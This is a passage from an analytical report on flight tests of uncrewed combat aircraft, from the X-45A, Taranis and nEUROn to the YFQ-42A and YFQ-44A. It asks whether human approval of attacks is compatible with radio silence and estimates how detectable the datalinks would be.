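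These strikes are also a poor precedent for how an uncrewed aircraft would handle the unexpected. If a bus full of civilians had parked beside the bunker since the photograph was taken, a pilot might have seen it and held off without having been told to look for buses. An uncrewed aircraft would do so only if its designers had prepared it for buses, or for unfamiliar objects in general. The pilot could also have missed the bus, since he had only a few seconds, a black-and-white heat image and shells bursting around him. The log entries for 23 and 25 January 1991 list weather and malfunctions as the reasons for unreleased bombs, so they don't show how often pilots held back because something looked wrong.

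A commander who sent an F-117 on a strike in radio silence left the final decision to a pilot who understood the orders and could answer for disobeying them. With an uncrewed aircraft, either software makes that decision or people make it before radio contact ends.

An uncrewed aircraft could, in one respect, be under closer control than the F-117. Engineers could build a receiving antenna into its skin so that it could pick up a cancellation order until just before weapon release. Hoehn had no such link after he left the tanker.

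## What the demonstrators X-45A, X-47B, Taranis and nEUROn tested

From 2002 onwards, the United States, Britain and a group of European countries led by France flew four uncrewed jets to find out how much of a combat pilot's work they could do. All four were demonstrators, built to test technology rather than to enter service. The American X-45A, the British Taranis and the European nEUROn flew practice attacks on ground targets, and the American X-47B tested landings on a ship.

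In the published descriptions, a person approves each attack over a working radio link. No public account describes a strike in full radio silence, or a trial in which a real listener tried to find one of these aircraft by its transmissions.

### X-45A: three commands and a bomb

Boeing built two X-45As for the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. NASA's *X-45 Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle (UCAV)* reports that the first flew for 14 minutes on 22 May 2002. The X-45A was intended to destroy the radars and missile launchers that protect enemy airspace. Software flew the aircraft, and a person on the ground, whom Boeing called the pilot-operator, made the larger decisions.

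The team rehearsed each mission with a T-33, an old jet trainer. It carried the X-45A's computers and flew on autopilot, with a pilot in the cockpit in case something went wrong. *J-UCAS Multi-ship Coordinated Flight Testing at Edwards* (Wise, 2004), a Boeing briefing with later updates, lists more than 120 flights by the T-33 and 64 by the X-45As.

In March 2004, before trying a guided bomb, Boeing had an X-45A send a radar image to its operator on the ground. Boeing (2004) reported that the aircraft did so "within the operational timeline and bandwidth constraints", but did not give the size of the image or the length of the transmission, which are needed to judge how easily a listener could notice it. The image was already in the aircraft's memory, so the flight tested the link and not the radar. Davis reports in *X-45A successfully releases inert weapon* that on 20 March an X-45A dropped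 an unguided dummy bomb, which cleared the bay without trouble.

On 18 April 2004, the X-45A dropped a 250-pound (113 kg) satellite-guided bomb from 35,000 feet over a Navy range at China Lake in California. According to DARPA's *J-UCAS X-45A Destroys Target* (2004), the operator sent three commands, which confirmed the target, armed the weapon and cleared the release. The aircraft's software then worked out when the target was within range, opened the bay doors and released the bomb. The bomb contained no explosive and landed within a few feet of the target.

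All three commands travelled to the aircraft and needed very little data, so a silent aircraft could have received them. The operator hardly needed a fresh picture, because the bomb steered itself to a set of coordinates and the target was a known object on a test range. In principle, the X-45A could have made this attack with its transmitters off. DARPA doesn't report anyone trying this, and its phrase "under human operator supervision" suggests that the aircraft was sending its status throughout.

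### Two aircraft and a threat that was not in the plan

In 2005 Boeing made the missions harder by adding pop-up threats. By then one operator could control both X-45As at once. On 4 February the pair were on patrol when they received an alert about a target. Their software compared the two aircraft's positions, fuel and simulated weapons and chose which one would attack. That aircraft changed course, and the pilot on the ground consented to it attacking a simulated anti-aircraft site, according to the Air Force Test Center's *The X-45A Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle Made its First Flight*. A second, disguised threat then appeared, and the other X-45A destroyed it in simulation.

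The Air Force Test Center's *Boeing X-45A UCAVs Flew Simulated Combat Missions* (2021) describes the same mission but doesn't mention the pilot's consent. Someone who read only that account could easily conclude that the two aircraft attacked without human approval. Short accounts of "autonomous" attacks therefore call for caution, because the writer may have left out the approval as obvious or uninteresting.

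On another flight that Boeing (2005) described in June, range staff switched on several transmitters that imitated missile radars. The software planned a new route outside the missiles' range, and the X-45A went on to a simulated attack while "always managed by the pilot-operator". The radar signals were real, so the aircraft had to respond to a defender's transmissions. Boeing doesn't mention anyone on the ground trying to detect the aircraft's own transmissions.

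The programme's last combat mission, on 10 August 2005, consisted of flights 63 and 64. The software planned a route into an area of 30 by 60 miles, and the pilot approved the plan before the two aircraft entered to destroy radars and launchers at known positions. When a simulated pop-up threat appeared, both aircraft avoided it, and the software again chose which one would attack based on position, weapons and fuel. SpaceWar's *Two Boeing X-45As Complete Graduation Combat Demonstration* (2005) reports that the simulated weapon drop came after the pilot authorised it. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Boeing X-45A J-UCAS* describes the pilot's role as checking the software's plan.

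Boeing had hoped to end the demonstration in July with a more realistic test, a live-weapon attack, according to Warwick's *J-UCAS concern as X-45s ready for co-ordinated strike*.

The software selected which aircraft would attack before the pilot authorised the attack. The pilot could accept or reject the plan, but there is no mention in the accounts of a rejection, how long the pilot took or what the pilot saw on the screen. The accounts are therefore good evidence that the approval step existed, though they provide little evidence of how much thought the pilot gave the decision.

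### The radio traffic behind an X-45A attack

The two aircraft must exchange data on their remaining fuel and weapons to choose which of them attacks. Wise describes a link that carried their positions and tracking errors between them in formation flight. A Boeing vice-president told Warwick that the two would also determine "in real time" which was better placed to take a radar image of the target. An aircraft that uses radar to find its target breaks radio silence even if it sends nothing to its operator.

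Radio contact was easy to maintain because the test area was small. Its longer side was less than 100 km, while the radio horizon is almost 390 km away at 29,000 feet (about 8,800 m), the height of the flight with the imitation missile radars. A nearby ground station could therefore stay in line of sight of the aircraft throughout, as could any enemy receiver.

On 9 December 2004, Boeing had a pilot in Seattle take control of an X-45A flying from California, nearly 900 miles away, through a UHF satellite link. The pilot controlled it for about six minutes and ordered several changes of height and speed (Boeing, 2004). On 27 January 2005, the team passed control of both X-45As from one ground pilot to another and back. Davis reports in *‘Line of Sight’ test brings out tactical side of X-45A* that the second pilot, who represented someone close to the threat, sat 100 feet from the first. Both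 flights tested whether control could move between stations, but not what the aircraft should do without a station controlling them.

Wise's briefing partly answers that question. The X-45A's mission plan had four levels: normal, "LOC" (presumably loss of communications), return to base and emergency. Each could send the aircraft to a different next waypoint. According to a note, the LOC path "may coincide with nominal route", so planners could have the aircraft continue its mission after losing contact, as a silent strike would require. Once the level had changed, the operator had to reset it before the aircraft could return to its normal path.

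The same briefing says the operator is "always in the loop with the ability to trump any system actions". This is true only while the aircraft can still receive commands. Wise doesn't explain what the software would do with an armed weapon on the LOC path. In the nearest test, which was much milder, one of two X-45As flying in formation left by itself after a simulated loss of its link with the other, and the operator ordered the other one out.

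### Taranis: a picture before the attack

BAE Systems built a single Taranis, which Britain's defence ministry and industry jointly funded. It first flew on 10 August 2013, for 15 minutes, "under the command of BAE Systems test pilot Bob Fraser", according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *First flight trials of Taranis aircraft*. The ministry kept the test location secret, but the trade press soon identified it as the Woomera range in South Australia.

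Three BAE engineers and test staff later explained how the aircraft worked, in a talk covered in AIN's *Taranis Flight Test Details Described* (2016). It had three modes:

- In automatic mode, Taranis followed a list of waypoints, each with instructions for speed, height and turn radius. The second test flight had 47 of them. This is roughly what an autopilot does in a crewed jet.
- In autonomous mode, which it could enter and leave only at specified waypoints, it chose its own path inside a box of airspace and searched for targets such as vehicles or aircraft shelters.
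- Manual mode was a backup for bringing the aircraft home. The crew never needed it, but turned it on for 90 seconds to check that it matched the simulations.

In autonomous mode, Taranis searched until its sensor found something that met criteria set before the flight. It then sent a picture to the ground station, where the mission commander judged whether it showed a valid target. The software set up an attack only if the commander approved. After the attack, it assessed the damage and needed authorisation to attack again. The test team also inserted pop-up missile sites during the search to see whether the aircraft would steer around them.

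This arrangement gives the commander more to judge than the three commands of April 2004 did, because the commander sees what the aircraft has found. It is also harder to reconcile with radio silence, because the aircraft must send the picture and receive an answer before it begins its attack run.

It is fairly certain that the flights AIN described were not flown in radio silence. Eleven people worked in the ground station, including the mission commander, the pilot, a range safety officer, operators for the sensor and the aircraft's systems, and five specialists in areas such as the engine, fuel and hydraulics. They could monitor the flight only if the aircraft kept sending data. The aircraft also carried a microphone so that the ground crew could listen for vibration. In planning the flights, the team took into account the risk that a turn would put the aircraft's body between its antenna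 and the station and blank the link. They treated lost contact as a hazard to the test, although a test of silent flight would have studied how the aircraft operated without contact.

### Flush antennas and a quiet desert

Taranis began its trials with a long air-data boom on its nose and blade antennas sticking out of its skin. For the second phase, in the winter of 2013–14, BAE replaced the boom with flush sensors. It also replaced some of the antennas with what its engineering director, Chris Garside, called "signature control variants". AIN's *Thundering Success for Taranis UCAV Demonstrator* reports that Garside wouldn't explain the term, but the 2016 talk described antennas that follow the shape of the skin.

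A flush antenna reflects much less radar energy than a blade antenna, but it does not hide the signal it sends. BAE's announcement that Taranis had flown in "fully stealth" form therefore described the aircraft's radar echo. The change of antennas does not show how long the aircraft transmitted or how widely the signal spread.

BAE chose Woomera partly for its "benign electromagnetic environment", meaning that few other signals would interfere with the link. This made it an easy place to test remote control. It would also have been a demanding place to test whether radio transmissions could escape detection, because there was little other radio traffic to mask them, but BAE has not reported that anybody set up receivers to look for them.

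The second phase included what Garside called "a realistic operational scenario". It ran from automatic taxi and take-off through a search, a simulated attack and a possible second attack to automatic landing. Garside said the system could plot its own path to the target but "seeks approval". AIN understood that the programme had no plan to drop a weapon.

In February 2014 the ministry announced that the flights "prove" Britain's lead in understanding uncrewed aircraft that can strike precisely "whilst remaining undetected". That is a strong conclusion to draw from these flights. At least the earliest used the protruding antennas, Taranis had released no weapon, and the ministry didn't say who had tried to detect it. In a display at the 2016 Farnborough air show, rather than in flight, BAE showed visitors a scenario in which an uncrewed aircraft goes silent and then calls for permission to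 attack.

### nEUROn: who could see it

Dassault Aviation led the nEUROn programme, with companies from Italy, Sweden, Spain, Greece and Switzerland. The aircraft first flew on 1 December 2012 from Istres in southern France and was still flying test missions long after the other demonstrators had stopped. Dassault Aviation's *Programme Milestones* gives a total of more than 170 flights.

From the start, Dassault wanted to test whether the nEUROn could find and identify ground targets by itself "without being detected". Dassault Aviation's *nEUROn* (2012) also lists two technical challenges that concern human control: "the place of the human factor within the mission loop" and releasing a weapon under the time pressure of "a fast decision loop". These phrases don't specify how fast the loop had to be or how much of it was left to a human.

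nEUROn's makers tested stealth more thoroughly than the other three programmes did, as far as public information shows. They first measured the aircraft's radar echo on the ground, in a chamber whose walls absorb radio waves to prevent reflections from anything else. Later, they flew it against real equipment. Aviation Week's *Defense Spotlight Neuron Development Testing* describes a 90-minute flight in France in which nEUROn faced four aircraft at once, carrying three types of fighter radar between them. Other French tests used a radar aircraft and air-to-air missiles with seekers.

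In 2015 nEUROn made 12 flights in Sardinia against ground radars and Eurofighter aircraft. Leonardo's *Full success for the Neuron flight test campaign* (2015) reports that these flights measured its radar cross-section and infrared signature. Another 11 flights followed in Sweden, testing how far away Gripen fighters, an early-warning aircraft and a ground-based system could each detect it.

Dassault twice describes the chamber results as "excellent" but gives no figures. Those trials covered only the aircraft's radar echo, not its own transmissions. Dassault also refers to trials in the "electromagnetic domain", a phrase that could include listening for transmissions, and early-warning aircraft often carry passive receivers as well as radar. Someone may therefore have listened for nEUROn's datalink, but neither the French nor the Swedish side has published any such results.

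### The Swedish bomb and the request for approval

On 2 September 2015, after a dress rehearsal, nEUROn dropped an inert 250 kg bomb from its internal bay over the Vidsel range in northern Sweden.

The Italian partner, Alenia Aermacchi, built nEUROn's weapon bay and called it "smart" because it contained part of the targeting system. SAE International's *Neuron's busy European summer involves flight test campaign* (2015) explains that the bay could automatically detect and recognise a target "in stealth mode", then allow the aircraft to send the commander in the ground station a request to approve the attack. Aviation Week describes the same sequence, in which the system finds, classifies and marks the target, sends a request for approval and then releases the weapon.

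These statements describe what the equipment could do. None of the accounts of the Vidsel drop reports that the bay found the target that day or that a request went to the commander, though somebody on the ground presumably gave the final permission. "Stealth mode" is also undefined, and could mean closed bay doors, a passive sensor, restricted transmissions or all of these. It cannot mean complete radio silence for the whole attack, because the request to the commander is a transmission.

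nEUROn was better suited than the X-45A to finding targets in radio silence. Its infrared camera, mounted behind a flush window, gave off no signal, whereas the X-45A took radar images. nEUROn also flew a fully programmed mission without steering commands from the ground, so it could in principle have flown most of the route without a link.

The French company Thales supplied nEUROn with a high-rate Ku-band (12–18 GHz) datalink that could send and receive at once, and a separate secure, low-rate UHF link. A half-metre antenna can produce a 3-degree beam in the Ku band, but at 400 MHz, in the UHF band, it would have to be about 17.5 m across, wider than nEUROn's 12.5 m wingspan. The UHF signal must therefore have spread widely, although a short, low-rate message doesn't need much power. It would make sense to send the picture over the Ku-band link and a status report over the UHF link, but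 the makers haven't said which one carried the request for approval.

Test ranges keep radio links to an aircraft open for safety and measurement. *T&E of Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles*, from Sweden's defence procurement agency FMV, describes stealth trials and a bomb release at Vidsel by an unnamed aircraft that is almost certainly nEUROn. The range services it lists include full coverage for the flight termination system, which lets safety staff end a flight that goes wrong, and for telemetry, the stream of measurements an aircraft sends to the ground. With telemetry running, the aircraft was transmitting on the day it dropped the bomb, whether or not its combat datalinks were on.

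### X-47B: ships, tankers and no weapons

The X-47B tested takeoffs and landings on an aircraft carrier but never carried out an attack. Northrop Grumman won the contract in August 2007 and built two of the aircraft, the first of which flew on 4 February 2011, according to AIN's *X-47B Accomplishes First Unmanned Aerial Refueling Mission* (2015). On 14 May 2013 one of them took off by catapult from the carrier USS George H.W. Bush, and on 10 July it landed on the ship twice.

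On the third attempt to land on the carrier that July, one of the X-47B's three navigation computers had a minor error, and the aircraft diverted to an airfield in Virginia. NAVAIR's *X-47B returns to Pax River concluding historic carrier demonstration phase* rightly treats this as useful practice. An uncrewed bomber in radio silence would need similar criteria for abandoning an attack.

On 22 April 2015 the X-47B achieved its programme's final objective, refuelling in flight, when it guided its probe into a tanker's hose and took on more than 4,000 pounds (1.8 tonnes) of fuel. FlightGlobal's *USN X-47B completes air-to-air refuelling test* reports that the aircraft exchanged messages with a system on the tanker. F-117 crews in 1991 had met their tankers without a radio call, by keeping to a timetable.

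The X-47B also depended on radio to land. According to The BayNet, the Navy modified the ship so that the aircraft, its mission operator and the ship's staff shared one digital network. The aircraft's command system also included TTNT, a high-rate datalink that Shephard Media's *Rockwell Collins provides TTNT for X-47B deck handling trials* praises for its long range and quick delivery of data. Constant contact is the right choice for a deck full of people and fuel, but because the X-47B relied on it, the aircraft's achievements have almost no bearing on whether an uncrewed aircraft can attack without contact.

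### The argument over its successor

The Navy could have taken up the harder question with UCLASS, the planned successor to the X-47B. UCLASS began as a stealthy aircraft that could get through modern air defences, but by 2014 the Navy's requirements put surveillance first (Breaking Defense, 2014).

The dispute became public at a hearing on 16 July 2014, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike (UCLASS) Requirements Assessment* (2015). Robert Martinage, a former deputy under secretary of the Navy, described two views of what the aircraft was for. Many in the Navy wanted it to keep watch around the carrier at all hours, including at night when the flight deck was closed, which led to a reported requirement of about 14 hours in the air without refuelling. The other view was that missiles might force carriers to stay 1,000 miles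 or more from an enemy's territory, so they needed an aircraft that could fly that far and attack defended targets.

Martinage argued that the 14-hour requirement would reduce the aircraft's stealth and payload, and that no later version could restore them. Randy Forbes, who chaired the seapower subcommittee that held the hearing, also expected the design to have "serious deficiencies" in survivability. Another witness, Ronald O'Rourke of the Congressional Research Service, noted that the analysis behind the requirements was done from 2009 to 2011 and updated until April 2013, before events that prompted talk of renewed great-power rivalry.

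The choice would have determined how much radio silence mattered. An aircraft circling a carrier 1,600 km offshore is far over the horizon from receivers on the enemy's coast, and even from an enemy aircraft flying above that coast. It can transmit with little risk that either will detect it, though satellites and ships still might. An aircraft sent inland would have to fly among the receivers. Forbes's opening statement covers endurance, survivability, payload and cost, but not how an operator would approve an attack inland.

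The Navy built neither version. GAO's *Unmanned Carrier-Based Aircraft System* (2016) found that the debate had delayed the contract by about three years. The Pentagon then changed the programme to develop a refuelling aircraft with some surveillance equipment. In an essay on the Joint Chiefs of Staff's website, Turner blames the Navy's reluctance to accept an uncrewed strike aircraft. Money and a real disagreement about the mission probably mattered too.

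One of the clearest public statements about voluntary radio silence nevertheless came from the programme for the tanker, Boeing's MQ-25. Boeing was demonstrating how crewed aircraft could direct it without communications from the ground station. Programme director Dave Bujold told reporters that in wartime a carrier would sometimes choose to "shut its radios down", according to Aviation Today's *Boeing Demos MQ-25 MUM-T Capabilities Without Ground Control Comms* (2021). Another speaker mentioned links that are "prohibited by policy" alongside links that are degraded or denied. Bujold was talking about hiding the ship, though, and the tanker carries no bombs that it could drop while out of contact.

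### The four programmes compared

| | X-45A | X-47B | Taranis | nEUROn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test flights | 2002–05, 64 flights | 2011–15 | 2013–15, number secret | From 2012, more than 170 |
| What software did | Planned routes, avoided threats, chose the attacker, ran the release sequence | Landed on a carrier, refuelled | Searched a box of airspace, matched targets, planned the attack | Flew a programmed mission; could recognise targets |
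| What a person approved | Route, target, arming and release | No attacks to approve | The target picture, before any attack run | The attack, before release, by the makers' description |
| Link to the operator | Line of sight; satellite in one trial | Digital network shared with the ship, including TTNT | Line of sight, details secret | Ku-band and UHF; the one used for the request is unpublished |
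| Weapons | Inert bombs in 2004, simulated in 2005 | None | Simulated | Inert bomb in 2015 |
| Radio silence as part of the test | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported; published stealth trials cover radar and infrared |

### What classification may hide

Of the four demonstrators, Taranis leaves the most room for an unpublished test of sending a target picture without a listener detecting the transmission. Its third phase of flights ended in August 2015, and BAE staff who spoke freely about the first two phases had no permission to discuss it. The chief engineer, Paddy Bourne, named "secure communications" among the fields in which the aircraft had pushed the limits. A sensible test team would try such a transmission in a late phase, with the stealth fittings in place and the basic flying already proven.

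France has also kept the important results secret. In early 2020 its air force flew nEUROn with five Rafale fighters and a radar aircraft, partly to study how an opponent might defend against a stealthy drone. In *nEUROn UCAV informing FCAS/SCAF development*, Jennings quotes the French procurement agency on "extremely rich lessons" from these flights, but the agency didn't publish them. France has since started work on a combat drone to accompany the Rafale. Dassault Aviation's *Unmanned combat aerial vehicle program kicks off* describes the drone as having "autonomous control (with man-in-the-loop)". The secret trials were presumably meant in part to study how that person will stay in the loop while the drone is avoiding detection.

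A hidden trial of this kind is less likely to have happened with the X-45A, because DARPA and Boeing publicised its main missions and most of its short career was spent on tests of basic functions. However, the public accounts cover only some of its 64 flights.

A government would have good reason to hide a silent strike test whether it worked or not. An enemy would learn from a success which signals to look for, and from a failure that looking was worthwhile. The lack of a public report is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried. But officials who publicly cite these demonstrators as proof that human approval is compatible with stealth are relying on flights in which, as far as outsiders can tell, the two never conflicted.

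In a direct test, the aircraft could fly the same route several times, sometimes transmitting nothing, sometimes sending one target picture and sometimes keeping the link open. A crew with passive receivers would try to find it without knowing which kind of flight it was. The test could still meet range safety requirements, because the aircraft can receive a termination command without transmitting and the Vidsel range can follow it with radar and optical trackers. The Swedish trials already had the range, the aircraft and the inert bomb, so they would have needed only a few more flights and a borrowed VERA passive tracking system.

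## Flight tests of uncrewed aircraft controlled from nearby fighters

People in ground stations approved the practice attacks by the X-45A and Taranis. The US Air Force now plans to have a fighter pilot flying nearby approve attacks by its collaborative aircraft, which are uncrewed jets that carry weapons and take orders from a crewed fighter. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered production versions of two designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, as Trevithick (2026) reported in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*. If the pilot approves the attacks, target pictures and orders have to travel only between the aircraft, not to or from a distant ground station.

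### Kendall's condition

In September 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, told reporters that armed collaborative aircraft had to be "under tight control", which for him included line-of-sight communications. An aircraft that lost contact would by default return to base, which "takes them out of the fight", according to Breaking Defense's *CCA drones may not be tied to NGAD, need line-of-sight control* (2024).

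Kendall was concerned with control rather than stealth, and his condition allows a link of up to about 825 km between two aircraft at 10,000 m. A fighter could therefore meet the condition from far behind the front, using a signal strong enough for listeners over a wide area to detect. It is also unclear whether he would accept one-way contact, in which a pilot sends orders to an aircraft that does not transmit.

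Most of the flight tests have taken place under Kendall's successor, Troy Meink. His comment on the October 2026 flight, described below, was about the speed of development. The U.S. Air Force set out its official position on weapons during his tenure in a July 2026 release, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. Under that position, only a human operator can decide to release a weapon, and the operator keeps command and control of the aircraft "at all times". Taken literally, this is stricter than Kendall's condition, which allowed for lost contact.

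In the same release, General Dale White, who oversees the Air Force's most important weapons programmes, said the aircraft could carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". This fits the official position if the pilot chooses the target and the software handles the launch, as on the X-45A. But if the parameters are an area and a description of possible targets, the aircraft would choose what to shoot, which fits that position badly. That arrangement would suit radio silence much better, since the pilot could send the parameters once and then stop transmitting.

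### What a short link saves

In the earlier example of two aircraft with narrow-beam antennas, flying 20 km apart instead of 200 cut the distance at which a ground receiver could detect the sender from about 85 km to 9 km.

Antennas that radiate equally in all directions lose almost all of this benefit. If both aircraft in the example used them, the 20 km link would need about 26 watts instead of 0.16 milliwatts. In free space, the same ground receiver could detect the signal from about 3,000 km, so only the horizon would limit detection. Spreading the signal over 100 MHz and sending it in a 10-millisecond burst would reduce this distance to about 300 km. To reduce it to 30 km, the two aircraft would also have to fly 2 km apart.

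Flying close together also defeats much of the purpose of collaborative aircraft. The Air Force wants them to extend the reach of a fighter's sensors and reduce the risk to its pilot, so they have to fly ahead. Flying farther ahead makes the pilot safer but also makes the link easier to detect. At 100 km, the narrow-beam link needs 25 times as much power as at 20 km, and the ground receiver could detect it from about 43 km.

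A nearby fighter has its own sensors, which a ground station lacks. If they already show the pilot the target, the pilot can transmit a short order and the uncrewed aircraft doesn't have to send anything. The fighter then takes the risk of transmitting, though its commanders would probably rather lose the uncrewed aircraft than the fighter. This method also works only for targets that the fighter can detect. A launcher under trees 50 km ahead may be visible only to the uncrewed aircraft's camera.

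Air combat is the easiest case. Trevithick reports that the Air Force intends it to be the first collaborative aircraft's main mission. A pilot often judges a distant aircraft from a track, a record of its position, height, speed and probable identity. A track might take 100 bytes, a thousandth the size of the target picture in the earlier example.

### The flights with an F-22

In the first of three reported flights, on 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot over the Nevada range used a tablet to direct an MQ-20, a General Atomics jet long used in tests as a stand-in for collaborative aircraft. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* describes the flight as a mock combat mission. Information about the flight comes mainly from the companies involved, which describe their roles differently. General Atomics announced the flight, and Lockheed Martin's research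 arm then said it had "led and orchestrated" the demonstration (Defense One, 2025). Lockheed Martin (2025) stated that the pilot sent "control directions" through an open interface in the cockpit.

EurAsian Times' *World’s Deadliest, F-22 Raptor, Gets Deadlier!* identifies the link as BANSHEE, a tactical datalink made by L3Harris. The name alone does not indicate whether the link transmitted in a narrow beam or in all directions, so the flight does not establish whether an F-22 could send such orders undetected.

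In the second flight, reported in February 2026, the pilot of an F-22 from Edwards Air Force Base in California again directed an MQ-20. According to Army Recognition, the pilot ordered it to follow waypoints, fly a combat air patrol and carry out a sequence for engaging an airborne threat. Military Times (2026) reports that a ground operator still controlled the YFQ-42A that month, when it flew for more than four hours using autonomy software from Collins Aerospace.

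The third flight, in early October 2026, was the first in which an F-22 pilot controlled one of the aircraft the Air Force is buying. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that crewed fighters had flown beside both types during the summer without controlling them. In October, the pilot gave a single YFQ-44A what the Air Force called "high-level tactical directives". The aircraft's software turned these into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks in real time, according to *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026).

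High-level orders help limit radio emissions. An order to patrol an area might take 100 bytes and remain valid for ten minutes, whereas steering the aircraft by hand would require a constant exchange of commands and positions. Software that flies the aircraft can therefore reduce radio traffic without taking over the decision to fire. The Air Force described only the orders sent in October, not what the YFQ-44A sent back, so it is unclear how much traffic the software saved.

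The US Navy's trial on 11 December 2025 was further from a real pairing because the fighter was simulated. NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* describes two BQM-177As, jets normally used as practice targets, flying off California with software called Hivemind. A virtual F/A-18 directed them to defend patrol areas against two simulated opponents. With no real fighter to transmit them, the orders must have reached the jets through the test range's equipment. The trial tested how the software responded to orders, but not a link between two aircraft.

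*First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in November 2026 collaborative aircraft flew in formation for the first time and practised tactics against opponents beyond visual range, again using Hivemind. Aircraft in a loose formation usually have to send each other their positions, even when the pilot has nothing to tell them. If every pair uses its own narrow beam, four aircraft need six links and ten need 45. Passing data along a chain would take fewer links, but the loss of one aircraft might then cut off several others.

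### Who ordered the missile shots

A YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert on 10 July 2026, judging by a photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *Test phase* (2026). *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) describes this as the Air Force's first live-fire test of a collaborative aircraft. The missile was aimed at a "digital target" that existed only as data.

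Trevithick quotes Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice-president, as saying that the company's software received a target track, an operator told the aircraft to attack, and the aircraft fired. According to the official release, too, a human operator made the decision. The operator was probably on the ground, since the F-22 didn't control a YFQ-44A until October.

Shushnar called the test a "beyond-line-of-sight strike", a phrase that the Air Force's release doesn't use. It could mean that the target was out of the aircraft's own view and the aircraft relied on a track from elsewhere, or that the operator was over the horizon and reached the aircraft through a relay. In the second case, the first American shot of this kind did not meet Kendall's condition.

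D'Urso (2026), in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*, reports that the YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 at a digital target in November 2026 over the China Lake range. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, quotes the Air Force on earlier flights that tested whether the aircraft carried out operator commands precisely. The article does not identify who authorised the shot.

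Rogoway points out that carrying the missile inside keeps the YFQ-42A's radar echo small. The YFQ-44A has no weapons bay and carries its missiles under its wings, where they reflect radar. A quiet datalink therefore helps the YFQ-42A more, because a defender is more likely to detect an armed YFQ-44A by radar anyway.

Neither American test required anyone to identify a real aircraft. Two foreign tests in December 2025 were more realistic in that respect. Trevithick reports that a Turkish Kizilelma launched two missiles, one at a target drone. Later that month, the Royal Australian Air Force and Boeing fired an AIM-120 from an MQ-28, and the missile successfully engaged a jet-powered target drone. But a target drone on a closed range is much easier to identify than an aircraft in a crowded war zone.

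An air-to-air attack also involves transmissions after the pilot approves it. On a long shot, the AIM-120 usually needs radio updates on the moving target from the launching aircraft or another one, and it switches on its own radar near the target. The enemy might therefore detect the attack a few seconds after the approval, even if it didn't detect the approval itself. The missile is already on its way by then, so detection is a greater threat to the launching aircraft than to the success of the shot.

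### A sensor that sends nothing

Of these tests, an MQ-20 flight on 24 February 2026, during a large exercise, came closest to emissions control. The aircraft used an infrared sensor to detect and track airborne threats and estimated their distance without radar, according to Military and Aerospace Electronics' *GA-ASI, U.S. Air Force demonstrate autonomy at exercise using IR sensing* (2026). The article, which relies on information from the aircraft's maker, mentions minimising electromagnetic emissions.

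An infrared sensor measures only the bearing to a target. Two aircraft can calculate the distance from their bearings, but they have to exchange data to do it. A single aircraft can calculate it without using radar or sending a message to a partner, by moving sideways and measuring how far the bearing shifts. If it moves 2.5 km in ten seconds, the bearing to a stationary object shifts by about 2.9 degrees at a distance of 50 km and 1.4 degrees at 100 km. An enemy aircraft is also moving, so the software has to combine measurements over a longer period, usually while its own aircraft manoeuvres.

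The flight tested a sensor that emits no signals, but the MQ-20 still transmitted by radio, using a datalink to satellites in low orbit to coordinate its actions.

A satellite link does not necessarily undo an aircraft's stealth, because its beam points upwards. But with the same antennas as in the earlier example, the aircraft would need about 750 times the power to reach a satellite 550 km overhead as to reach a fighter 20 km away. A ground receiver could then detect the side lobes from about 230 km instead of 9 km. A larger antenna on the satellite would reduce both the power needed and the detection range.

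The tablet matters even less to stealth if it is connected by cable. National Security Journal reports that the F-22 kit costs about $86,000, including the tablet, cables and communication tools. A tablet with its Wi-Fi left on might transmit 100 milliwatts, about 600 times as much as the 20 km narrow-beam link, although the cockpit would block part of the signal. According to the same article, the F-22's existing encrypted data system is expected to carry the orders at first. Encryption doesn't hide the signal itself, however.

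Only the published account of the February flight mentions limiting emissions, and it does so in connection with the sensor. None of the accounts of these tests describes an opponent listening for the datalink. The word "contested" in a military announcement does not establish that there was one. For example, the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes YFQ-44A flights that refined procedures for operating "in a contested environment", but the procedures were for deploying and sustaining the aircraft.

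| Date | Uncrewed aircraft | Who gave the orders | Link named in accounts | What was simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2025 | MQ-20 | F-22 pilot | BANSHEE | Combat mission |
| 11 December 2025 | Two BQM-177As | Virtual F/A-18 | None | Fighter and opponents |
| Reported February 2026 | MQ-20 | F-22 pilot | "Tactical data link" | Combat |
| 24 February 2026 | MQ-20 | Operator, location not given | Low-orbit satellite | No weapon reported |
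| 10 July 2026 | YFQ-44A | Operator, probably on the ground | None | Target |
| Early October 2026 | YFQ-44A | F-22 pilot | None | Combat tasks |
| November 2026 | YFQ-42A | Operator, location not given | None | Target |

### Cockpit, command aircraft or ground

*Cockpit or Command Center?*, a 2024 study from CSIS, another Washington think tank, compares four places from which a person could control uncrewed aircraft: a fighter cockpit, a radar and command aircraft (AWACS), a command centre, and a position with troops on the ground. The study, whose authors include three serving colonels, describes a trade-off between reacting quickly to surprises and coordinating a whole campaign, and it assigns control according to the mission.

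CSIS doesn't compare the options by their radio emissions, but the table gives a rough comparison. It uses illustrative distances and assumes the same antennas and data rate throughout, so the power needed grows with the square of the distance.

| Controller | Missions CSIS thinks suitable | Distance | Power, compared with 20 km | Main exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter pilot | Air combat, searching for mobile ground targets | 20 km | 1 | Pilot's orders go forward, towards the enemy |
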